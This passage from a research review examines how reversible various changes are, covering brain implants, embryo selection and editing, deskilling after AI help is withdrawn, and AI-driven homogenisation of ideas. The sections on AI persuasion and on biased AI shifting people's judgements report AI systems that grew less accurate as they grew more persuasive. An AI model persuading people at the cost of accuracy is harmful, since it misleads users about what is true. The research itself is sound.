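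Removing a device doesn't always return people to their earlier condition. Some people with Parkinson's disease have had life-threatening withdrawal reactions after losing their stimulators. Removal can also rule out another implant. Hansson describes a woman who asked surgeons to take out her cochlear implant, which had given her some hearing, because she wanted to strengthen her identity as a member of the Deaf community. The surgeons warned her that they could never give her another one in either ear. She had it removed anyway, and in her case the removal was less reversible than the implantation.

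Ethics committees could require researchers to plan for all this before a trial begins. In *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, Bassil and Jongsma (2025) asked 11 Dutch committees about trials they had reviewed. Only three answered, giving information on 29 trials. They had discussed removal in eight of these and not in 20, and the question didn't apply to the remaining trial. When they considered psychological harm, they were concerned with implanting the device rather than removing it.

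Researchers did not necessarily abandon the participants in those 20 trials, because many of the devices were already part of standard care and ordinary hospitals could look after them. The committees were more careful with experimental brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a computer or artificial limb. They discussed removal in both trials of these devices. One committee objected to a plan to remove an implant after a year, arguing that participants who benefited should be able to keep it. But in one trial of spinal cord stimulators, participants learnt what their options were only after the trial had ended.

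In March 2026 China approved an implant that helps paralysed people to use their hands. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, describe it as the first invasive brain–computer interface that any country has approved for clinical use. They argue that a person can validly consent, before the implant operation, to having the device removed later, but that this consent may lose its authority once the device has become part of how the person acts. They note that Hubei Province has set an official fee of 3,139 yuan for removing such a device, although there is no matching arrangement for people who want to keep one.

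Zhao and Lin want researchers to ask for consent again at set points, such as when a participant has learnt to control the device and shortly before the trial ends. An ethics committee would keep reviewing each participant's situation, and leaving a study would no longer count as agreeing to surgery. Participants who came to experience the device as part of themselves would keep it by default, unless it posed a serious health risk that doctors couldn't manage.

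They acknowledge that people who keep a device may face infections, high costs and obsolete equipment, and may be unable to get a newer one. Their default would have helped Leggett only if somebody had also paid for maintenance. The default also gives great weight to a preference that the device may have helped create, though ignoring what a competent person now wants seems worse.

### Choosing an embryo and editing one

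Unlike the effects of an implant, a heritable change can pass to a person's descendants. Parents having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose between embryos. A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and has their DNA read, and a company calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants. The parents could have conceived any of these embryos by chance, so selection adds no new variants to the gene pool. Germline editing alters the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and can introduce a variant that neither parent has.

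Nobody can undo embryo selection or embryo editing for the resulting child. A woman who regrets that her parents selected her has no earlier version of herself to restore, because the other embryos would have become other people. An edited person does have an original, unedited genome, but no existing technique could restore it in every cell of an adult's body.

Descendants have more options, because embryo selection can reverse a simple edit within a generation. If an edit affects one copy of one gene, each child of a carrier has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A carrier who had IVF could choose an embryo without the edit, and with five embryos there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one would lack it.

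Edits intended to raise cognitive ability would be much harder to remove. Each relevant variant has a very small effect, so a noticeable gain would require many edits. With ten edits on ten different chromosomes, only about one embryo in a thousand would lack all of them. Descendants might be able to reverse the changes by editing, if editing had become safe by then.

Later generations can more easily reverse the effects of embryo selection. If only one couple selects an embryo, the predicted genetic advantage halves with each generation. If everyone selected, the advantage wouldn't fade by itself, but after a generation or two the variants that parents had passed over would still be common, so later parents could select for them.

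### How much selection could raise cognitive ability

The expected IQ gain from embryo selection depends on the number of embryos and on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation within a family is about 10.6 points. The expected gain over an average embryo is then 10.6 × r × k, where r is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, and k is the number of standard deviations by which the highest score is expected to exceed the average. The value of k is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, and 1.54 for ten.

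| Number of embryos | Gain if r = 0.15 | Gain if r = 0.25 | Gain if r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |

Published estimates are in this range. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points. Shai Carmi, a geneticist who worked on that study, put the gain at three to four points in 2025. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was telling customers to expect more than six points, which by this formula requires a correlation of about 0.37.

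These are averages, and the result for any one child is very uncertain. With ten embryos and a correlation of 0.25, the chosen embryo would grow up to have a higher IQ than a randomly chosen sibling only about six times in ten. The gain is smaller if the first-choice embryo fails to implant, and most scores work less well for people without European ancestry. The first baby known to come from polygenic selection was born in 2020, so nobody can yet compare adults who were selected with adults who weren't. If selection had a harmful side effect that appeared at age 30, parents would have been choosing the same variants for decades before anyone noticed.

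American companies already sell comparisons of embryos on predicted IQ and other traits. Nucleus Genomics began offering them in June 2025 for $5,999, and Herasight, which launched publicly the next month, charges up to $50,000. No US federal law forbids this. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, but the *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British patients had obtained their embryos' data and sent it to Herasight.

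The law on editing is much stricter. The only known children with deliberately edited genomes are three born in China after the scientist He Jiankui tried to make them resistant to HIV. He announced the first births in 2018, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. Since 2015, the US Congress has used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials. Even so, in 2025 the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos to prevent disease could be safe.

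### Removing the cause and removing the effects

Drugs are the easiest of these interventions to stop, but their effects can continue afterward. Some people who take antipsychotics for months or years develop tardive dyskinesia, involuntary movements that can continue long after the last dose. Healthy people who take stimulants face different risks because they use different drugs, often for much shorter periods.

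| Change | Can anyone remove the cause? | Do the effects go with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Yes, by stopping, though dependence can make this hard | Usually, but some can last for years |
| Brain implant | Usually, by switching it off or by surgery | Some stop quickly, while tissue damage, reorganisation and grief may remain |
| Embryo selection | Not for the child, but later parents can choose differently | Not for the child, but a single family's advantage fades over generations |
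| Germline editing | Not for the child, but descendants may be able to select against a simple edit | Only in descendants who don't inherit the edit |

The evidence is best for drugs and implants, and most of it comes from people who are ill. When doctors switch off a Parkinson's patient's stimulator, the patient returns to an illness that has probably got worse since the operation. A healthy person would return to ordinary abilities, and might either accept them more easily or resent losing an advantage. Illness also complicates the psychological findings. Pugh notes that some patients struggle after successful treatment because their illness had been at the centre of their lives for so long, a problem that healthy users wouldn't have.

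Almost no implant yet enhances cognition. In one of the nearest attempts, a 2018 experiment by Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues, precisely timed stimulation helped people remember about 15 per cent more words from a list. The 25 participants had epilepsy and already had temporary electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether months of stimulation would change their values or their abilities without it. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* calls for a halt to implants for healthy people until researchers understand their effects on the mind. To find out whether those effects are reversible, researchers would have to assess people before implantation, while they had the device and after its removal. Vooijs and colleagues found no study that had done this systematically, even for patients.

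## Controlled experiments on skill and judgement after AI help is removed

Researchers can study healthy people by giving them AI help and then withdrawing it, because a chatbot is much easier to take away than a brain implant. A complete test would measure people four times: before they have AI, while they use it, just after they lose it, and some months later. It would also need a comparison group that never has AI, since people improve with practice.

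The invented scores below show why each measurement matters. Everyone practises without AI during the last three months.

| Group | Before | With AI available to AI users | Just after AI is withdrawn | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has AI | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Has AI, then catches up | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Has AI and stays behind | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Has AI and loses skill | 50 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

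Most experiments so far stop at the third test, taken after AI help is removed, so they can show a shortfall but not how long it lasts. Researchers who stop there can't tell who will catch up and who will stay behind. If they also skip the first test, taken before AI help begins, they can't tell whether AI users got worse or only failed to improve.

### Learning with and without AI

The best-known trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, compared three groups of pupils, nearly 1,000 in total, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers.

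During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor pupils largely avoided this harm, but their large gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Adults learning at work may face the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that this half averaged 50 per cent in a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked alone. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in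 code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI users weren't significantly faster. The trial doesn't show the loss of an existing skill, because the quiz tested material that was new to everyone.

The measured gap between people who lose AI help and people who never had it depends on how researchers screen participants. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, removed it without warning, and set three more. AI users solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, and a comparison group without AI solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and someone who couldn't do fractions could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. They therefore ran a second experiment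 and screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, with AI users solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent. AI users had also skipped more problems in the first experiment, a sign of giving up, but in the second that difference was not statistically significant.

Few researchers have tested people more than an hour or so after removing AI help. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a talk on an AI topic with or without ChatGPT. Forty-five days later, 85 of them took a surprise test. The ChatGPT users averaged 57.5 per cent and the others 68.5 per cent.

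This is better evidence that a shortfall can last, but it doesn't show that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, because nobody tested the students just after they had prepared. The paper's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100 per cent. The ChatGPT users also studied for only 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, and adjusting for study time reduces the gap from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65. Nobody gave the students a reason to study the material again, so the trial measured how much they retained without revision rather than whether they could catch up.

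Other experiments have found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a set of tasks did no worse than others on follow-up questions without it. Those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Some tasks may teach people something even when AI does much of the work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these experiments and concludes that these studies alone do not establish durable skill loss.

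### How people use the help

People who let AI do the thinking tend to score worst afterwards. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants and found that the four who handed all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, close to the average for people without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI users had no reliable advantage in a board game after the AI was removed, except those who had often explained their reasoning to it.

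In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, and those who never used it solved 89 per cent. This last group did 12 percentage points better than the people who had no AI to use. Not using the AI can't have taught them much, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, though the pretest of three easy questions showed no significant difference. The people who asked for hints may have differed in similar ways, so these results don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking better questions.

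*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a stronger design in one respect, because it measures people's skill at logic puzzles without AI before and after a period when they can ask it for help. When help cost less, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. But because people chose whether to ask, those who did may have been the ones who found the puzzles hard.

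The evidence for GPT Tutor is better, because Bastani and colleagues assigned pupils to it. Their result suggests that designers can prevent much of the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that another approach, feedback that makes people reflect on their own thinking, reduces how much they offload to AI. People who offload less may keep more skill, but only a later test without AI could show this.

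A protective design also has to appeal to people who may not see a need for it. After the unassisted rounds of the board game, people who had used AI rated their own success higher than the comparison group rated theirs, although they hadn't reliably played better. They therefore didn't meet the first condition for reversal, which is noticing the harm. A pupil who thinks the chatbot has taught her algebra has no reason to ask for a version that makes her work harder.

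### Essays and brain activity

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing reversal. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used a large language model (the type of AI behind ChatGPT), 18 used a search engine, and 18 had no tools. The AI users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, and they struggled to quote from essays they had just written.

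Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had written with AI wrote without it, and vice versa. The former AI users showed reduced brain connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of lower engagement, and used the term "cognitive debt" for the downside of relying on AI.

In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that it would have needed about 159 participants to detect effects of a typical size. They also found contradictory statements in the paper about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. They add that weaker brain connectivity doesn't necessarily mean that someone is thinking less. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported similar warnings against reading too much into a small experiment.

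A more basic problem with the crossover is that the former AI users were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the people who had always worked alone had done so three times before. The former AI users' weaker connectivity could therefore reflect a lack of practice rather than an effect of AI on their brains. Nobody recorded the participants writing alone at the start, so there is no baseline. Stanković and colleagues point out that a group that kept the same tool throughout would have helped to separate the effect of switching from the effect of writing about a familiar topic. The study also ended after this fourth session, so it can't show whether the former AI users would have caught up in later sessions.

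### A fall in detection in Polish clinics

These experiments mostly concern people who were still learning. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, instead studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

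This was a before-and-after observation, not an experiment. It had no comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, since the 95 per cent confidence interval given by HMP Global Learning Network runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The patients' age and sex don't explain it either, because the researchers adjusted for both. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

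Workload is a plausible alternative explanation. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the second three, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The doctors were experienced and still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI, several times a week, so it would be surprising if they had lost so much skill so quickly. They might instead have become less vigilant after getting used to a machine that pointed things out. A lapse in attention could harm patients just as much as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to correct.

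A longer study in Japan found no such fall. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better at it without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. The study shows that regular use of AI needn't make doctors worse, but it was also observational, and took place at a single hospital, so it doesn't prove that the Polish result was a mistake. Neither study measured doctors' detection rates after AI was permanently removed.

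### How quickly lapsed skills return

Psychologists have studied relearning since at least 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how long he took to memorise lists of nonsense syllables and to relearn them after a delay. After a month he could recall very little, but relearning a list took about a fifth less time than learning it the first time. Psychologists call this difference savings, and it means a person who fails a test may still be closer to passing it than someone who never learnt the material.

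Physical skills fade much more slowly. Edwin Fleishman and James Parker (1962) trained people on a task that resembled flying an aircraft by radar, then retested them after up to two years without practice. They had lost very little skill, and regained it within the first few minutes of the retest. A review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that people who stop practising generally lose mental skills faster than physical ones.

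Airline pilots show the same difference. Autopilots do most of the flying on modern airliners, so pilots may go long periods with little practice flying by hand. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots were a little rusty, but most could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. But in a larger study of 126 pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) found that long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less precisely by hand than short-haul pilots.

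Chatbots mostly take over mental work, so experiments on steering and tracking probably overstate how well people will keep the skills they hand over to AI. Still, a professional who learnt a skill thoroughly and then let it lapse can usually regain some of it with a refresher course. None of the trials by Bastani, Shen and Tamkin, Liu, Kosmyna or Barcaui gave people further practice after the AI was gone and then retested them, as researchers would need to do to measure recovery.

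### Skills that nobody learns

Deskilling can mean losing a skill or never acquiring it, and a refresher course helps only people who once had the skill. Over several decades, failure to acquire a skill is likely to be harder to reverse than loss. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, each works for 40 years, and 25 retire and are replaced every year. If AI leads all of them to stop practising a skill, the profession still has 1,000 people at that point who once had it. If current members keep practising but new entrants never learn, only 500 people have the skill after 20 years, and nobody does after 40.

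For much of that time, the change might do little visible harm, because experienced members would catch the AI's mistakes and the newcomers' work would look as good as everyone else's. But by the time mistakes began to get through, the people who could have taught the skill might have retired, leaving organisations unable to do the work without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that ordinary data on AI use mostly record how people use the skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether the next generation is forming its own. Such data would therefore give little warning if people were learning less. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. It argues that controlled studies can measure learning but are too small to show whether this is happening, while data from AI products cover enough people but don't measure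 learning.

Two observational studies address this gap. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records from a commercial mathematics platform covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, follows 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that doesn't prevent them from using AI, and matches them with entrants to international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao notes that two programmers can submit equally good work online even if one has used AI to practise more and the other to avoid practising. The results suggest that qualifying rounds without AI admit the first kind of programmer and exclude the second.

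Such supervised tests could help institutions meet the first condition for reversal. A hospital that tested its trainees without AI every year would notice a decline while older colleagues were still there to teach them. A controlled experiment over the same period would be much harder to run, because researchers would have to keep some trainees away from AI for years.

### Bias that people pick up from AI

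AI can also affect the judgement people need to decide whether something has gone wrong. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 people, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. In one, people judged whether groups of 12 faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time. An AI system trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

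Glickman and Sharot then gave the task to new participants, who each time gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. As the session went on, even the answers they gave before seeing the AI's shifted towards its bias, from about 50 per cent "sad" to 56 per cent. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no such shift. Participants also underestimated how much a biased AI system had influenced them.

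The bias therefore carried over to judgements that people made before seeing the AI's next answer. It could reinforce itself if engineers trained the next system on the biased answers. But these results come from within a session, and they don't show that people would still see sadder faces a month later. In another of the experiments, people who worked with an accurate AI system became more accurate themselves. Replacing a biased system with a better one might therefore also correct its users, provided that someone still had an independent way to tell which was better.

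### How long AI persuasion lasts

Persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers have followed people for weeks or months after a conversation with AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Some discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to talk them out of it, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated. In the first group, belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was the same size two months later.

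Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions on political issues were more likely to drift back. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 AI models. Among the participants contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had been more persuasive than champion debaters, but a larger immediate effect doesn't necessarily last longer.

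A single follow-up can't show where such a decline will end. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 4 points remain after a month. If the effect keeps shrinking by 60% a month, about 0.6 points will remain after three months. But if the 4 points are a settled change of mind, they could last for years.

People who talk to an AI system regularly might also stay persuaded even if the effect of each conversation fades. Suppose a person has a similar conversation every month, each one adds 10 points, and 40 per cent of the total remains a month later. The shift would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. It would disappear within a few months if the conversations stopped. The changed opinion could therefore last for decades and still be reversible, so long as the person was free to stop and had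 some reason to.

The two studies' results may differ because the participants started from different positions. Many people have no firm opinion on a particular policy, so a new argument can move them easily, and the next one they hear can move them back. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory may have learnt a specific fact that the theory can't explain. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims for Costello and his co-authors and found that 99 per cent were true. In Hackenburg's political experiments, by contrast, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Neither study went on to give participants strong evidence against what the AI had told them, so neither tested whether people persuaded by AI could still be persuaded by someone else.

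## Usage data on chatbots and the diversity of ideas

Few experiments on AI help have followed people for more than a month or two. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to a small number of chatbots, and companies train new versions partly on how people respond to the old ones. An influence too weak to matter in a laboratory might therefore build up over years. Researchers have looked for this buildup in records of ordinary life, such as chat logs, podcasts and college application essays.

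Chatbot usage data can show homogeneity, meaning that people's ideas or words have become more alike, or dependence, meaning that people struggle to manage without the tool. Both differ from lock-in, which leaves far fewer long-run outcomes likely than before. Homogeneity can be temporary, as when a whole country picks up the same slang one summer and drops it by the next. Dependence can occur without homogeneity, since someone who can't write a letter without a chatbot may hold opinions that nobody else shares. A country's politics may well be locked in if it has two hostile camps that will never change their minds, even though the country isn't homogeneous.

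### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that chatbots could turn homogeneity into lock-in. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, which is narrower than the definition in terms of probability that Finnveden and his co-authors use. They hypothesize that people and AI will reinforce each other's beliefs until a population settles on false ones that evidence can hardly shift.

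In a simple illustration of the mathematical model, 100 people want to know the depth of a lake. In every round, each person takes a rough measurement and tells an AI adviser what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines the 100 beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence and becomes more confident, although it already includes their own earlier belief. They then report this extra confidence to the AI, which counts it again.

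Whether the double counting leads the group astray depends on a threshold:

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

N − 1 is the number of people, since N also counts the AI. λ1 is the AI's trust in each person, and λ2 is each person's trust in the AI. A trust level of 1 means giving the other side's stated confidence full weight, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the product (N − 1)λ1λ2 is 1 or less, everyone's belief eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability of that is zero. With 100 people and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so slightly more trust on either side leads the group to become confident in something false. When the researchers ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time.

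Above the threshold, confidence grows faster than evidence because each person adds one measurement of their own per round, while the feedback loop multiplies the confidence they already have. The table, calculated from the model's equations, shows each person's confidence as the number of independent measurements that would justify it.

| Round | Measurements made by the whole group | Each person's confidence if both trust levels are 0.05 | If both are 0.1 | If both are 0.15 |
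|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 30 | 155 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 26 | 110 | 9,600 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 39 | 240 | 550,000 |

With trust at 0.15, by round 30 each person is as sure as if they had 550,000 measurements, though the whole group has made only 3,000, so another measurement has almost no effect on what they believe. The first few rounds largely determine where the group ends up, much as early draws do in a Pólya urn.

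In this model, a belief can be false and still be close to the truth. People's measurement errors are independent, so they mostly cancel. With trust at 0.15, the group would typically be off by only about a twentieth of the usual error in one measurement. The danger would be much greater if everyone began with the same mistake, because the early errors wouldn't cancel and later evidence would arrive too late to correct them.

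Qiu and colleagues warn that trust may fall as groups grow, so the threshold may be harder to reach than it looks for a chatbot with millions of users. They suggest that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends. The AI could also trust each person less. If it gave each of the 100 people a hundredth of full trust, the product would equal λ2, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users would also pull the group back towards the truth.

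The change is also reversible in the model. Each person keeps a running average of their own measurements, separate from what the AI tells them, and anyone who stopped trusting the AI would return to that average at once. But nobody would see a reason to stop trusting it, since everyone is certain and everyone agrees. Real people might find it harder to go back, because they seldom keep a record of what they would have thought on their own.

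### A simulation with opinions instead of numbers

Qiu and colleagues then ran a version of the model in which the participants held opinions. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with views on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. GPT-4.1-Nano also played an authority that could see the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and then updated their views.

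The researchers rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether people would remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions on this began in two camps with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

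This is weak evidence about people, because the instructions encouraged the result. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, and told them to take an unambiguous stance rather than call the issue complex. The second instruction may explain some of the movement towards the extremes. The simulated people also never received new evidence about their topic, so the simulation can show opinions converging but can't test whether the shared opinion would resist correction. Qiu and colleagues would like future simulations to include such evidence.

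### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a separate website between April 2023 and May 2024. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and sorted them into a hierarchy of clusters. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

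The paper's main measure of diversity is based on the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. The larger that cluster is, the less the two concepts have in common. A score of 0 means all the concepts are identical, and 1 means they are all unrelated. In a tree of a million concepts, the score would be 0.5 if the smallest shared cluster always contained a thousand.

Over the year, the diversity of users' value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. These opposite trends were both statistically significant, so they don't support a general claim that people's ideas narrow as they use chatbots. Users may have taken some kinds of task to GPT-4, the stronger model, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden ideas.

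They also tested whether the slope of the trend changed when the site replaced a model with a newer version, which OpenAI had trained on more recent human data. Most other influences on what people write, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, shouldn't change the slope suddenly on the day of an update. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates with enough data. Their other measures of diversity mostly showed the same result for two of the updates but were unclear for the third.

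A bend in the trend could still mean that different people had begun to use the site. The researchers therefore followed the most active 1 per cent of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed after an update, allowing for language, date and other factors. All six measures fell, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure was just short of significance, with a p-value of 0.07. The fact that all six fell is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures draw on overlapping data and tend to move together.

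Qiu and colleagues say that they couldn't rule out every other explanation and aren't certain why the drops occurred. An update changes several things at once, including how well the model works and therefore what people use it for. A bend in the trend can't show that the drop happened because the model had learnt from its users, which is the part of the loop that matters most for the hypothesis. The measure also tracks what people write about, not what they believe, so someone who asked only about abortion for a month would get a low diversity score even if they changed their mind twice.

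WildChat's users may be unusual, too. Qiu and colleagues assume that these users resemble ChatGPT users in general, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that WildChat users differed from Bing Copilot users, and warned that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found path dependence in individual users in the same collection. They separated what 7,955 people asked for from how they phrased it. People settled on a way of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations, and wordings they had tried early on came up 5 to 50 times more often later. Those whose early phrasing was more varied kept using the chatbot for longer. Zhu and colleagues don't claim that the early choices caused the later ones, and some people may have brought their usual way of writing with them.

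These habits could also loosen. People who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment with their phrasing again. OpenAI has since replaced the models in WildChat, so its users have probably had several more chances to break their habits. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how people use current chatbots.

### Whether ideas become varied again

The evidence for homogeneity is stronger in creative work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. The AI users' ideas, designs and writing were more alike. The effect was small, and it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem rather than think freely.

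Johnson, Duckworth and Green found a similar change outside the laboratory by comparing the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The wording became more varied, but the ideas became less so, both within each essay and from one essay to the next. Three controlled experiments indicated that using AI could produce this combination. The more varied wording might make it harder for an admissions officer to notice the narrower range of ideas.

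It is less clear whether variety returns when people stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 students for seven days and surveyed them again 30 days later. Students with ChatGPT did more creative work while they had it and returned to their starting level without it, but their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer found further signs of lasting similarity in studies that gave people new tasks after they had worked with AI. They call the evidence preliminary, and Dolan notes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026) that it comes from a small group of studies. A difference that lasts days or weeks could still fade within a year.

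How people work with AI affects how much variety their ideas lose. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that diversity falls as more people adopt the same AI agent, but that more varied agents and closer step-by-step collaboration help preserve it. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people worked with an AI that asked them questions, and their revised ideas were more varied than their original ones.

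But using several companies' products may not provide enough variety. Dolan describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people. A single chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. A population that moved from one chatbot to another might therefore recover little of its earlier diversity.

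### Chatbot words in human speech

Podcasts provide a much longer record of whether an influence fades. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 824,634 episodes of mostly unscripted conversation, and they have since extended the dataset to April 2026. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, especially "delve". People who say such a word in spontaneous conversation have made it part of their own vocabulary, whereas a writer may only have pasted it from a chatbot.

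To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined usage data for other words that ChatGPT didn't favour and that had followed a similar trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than expected, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

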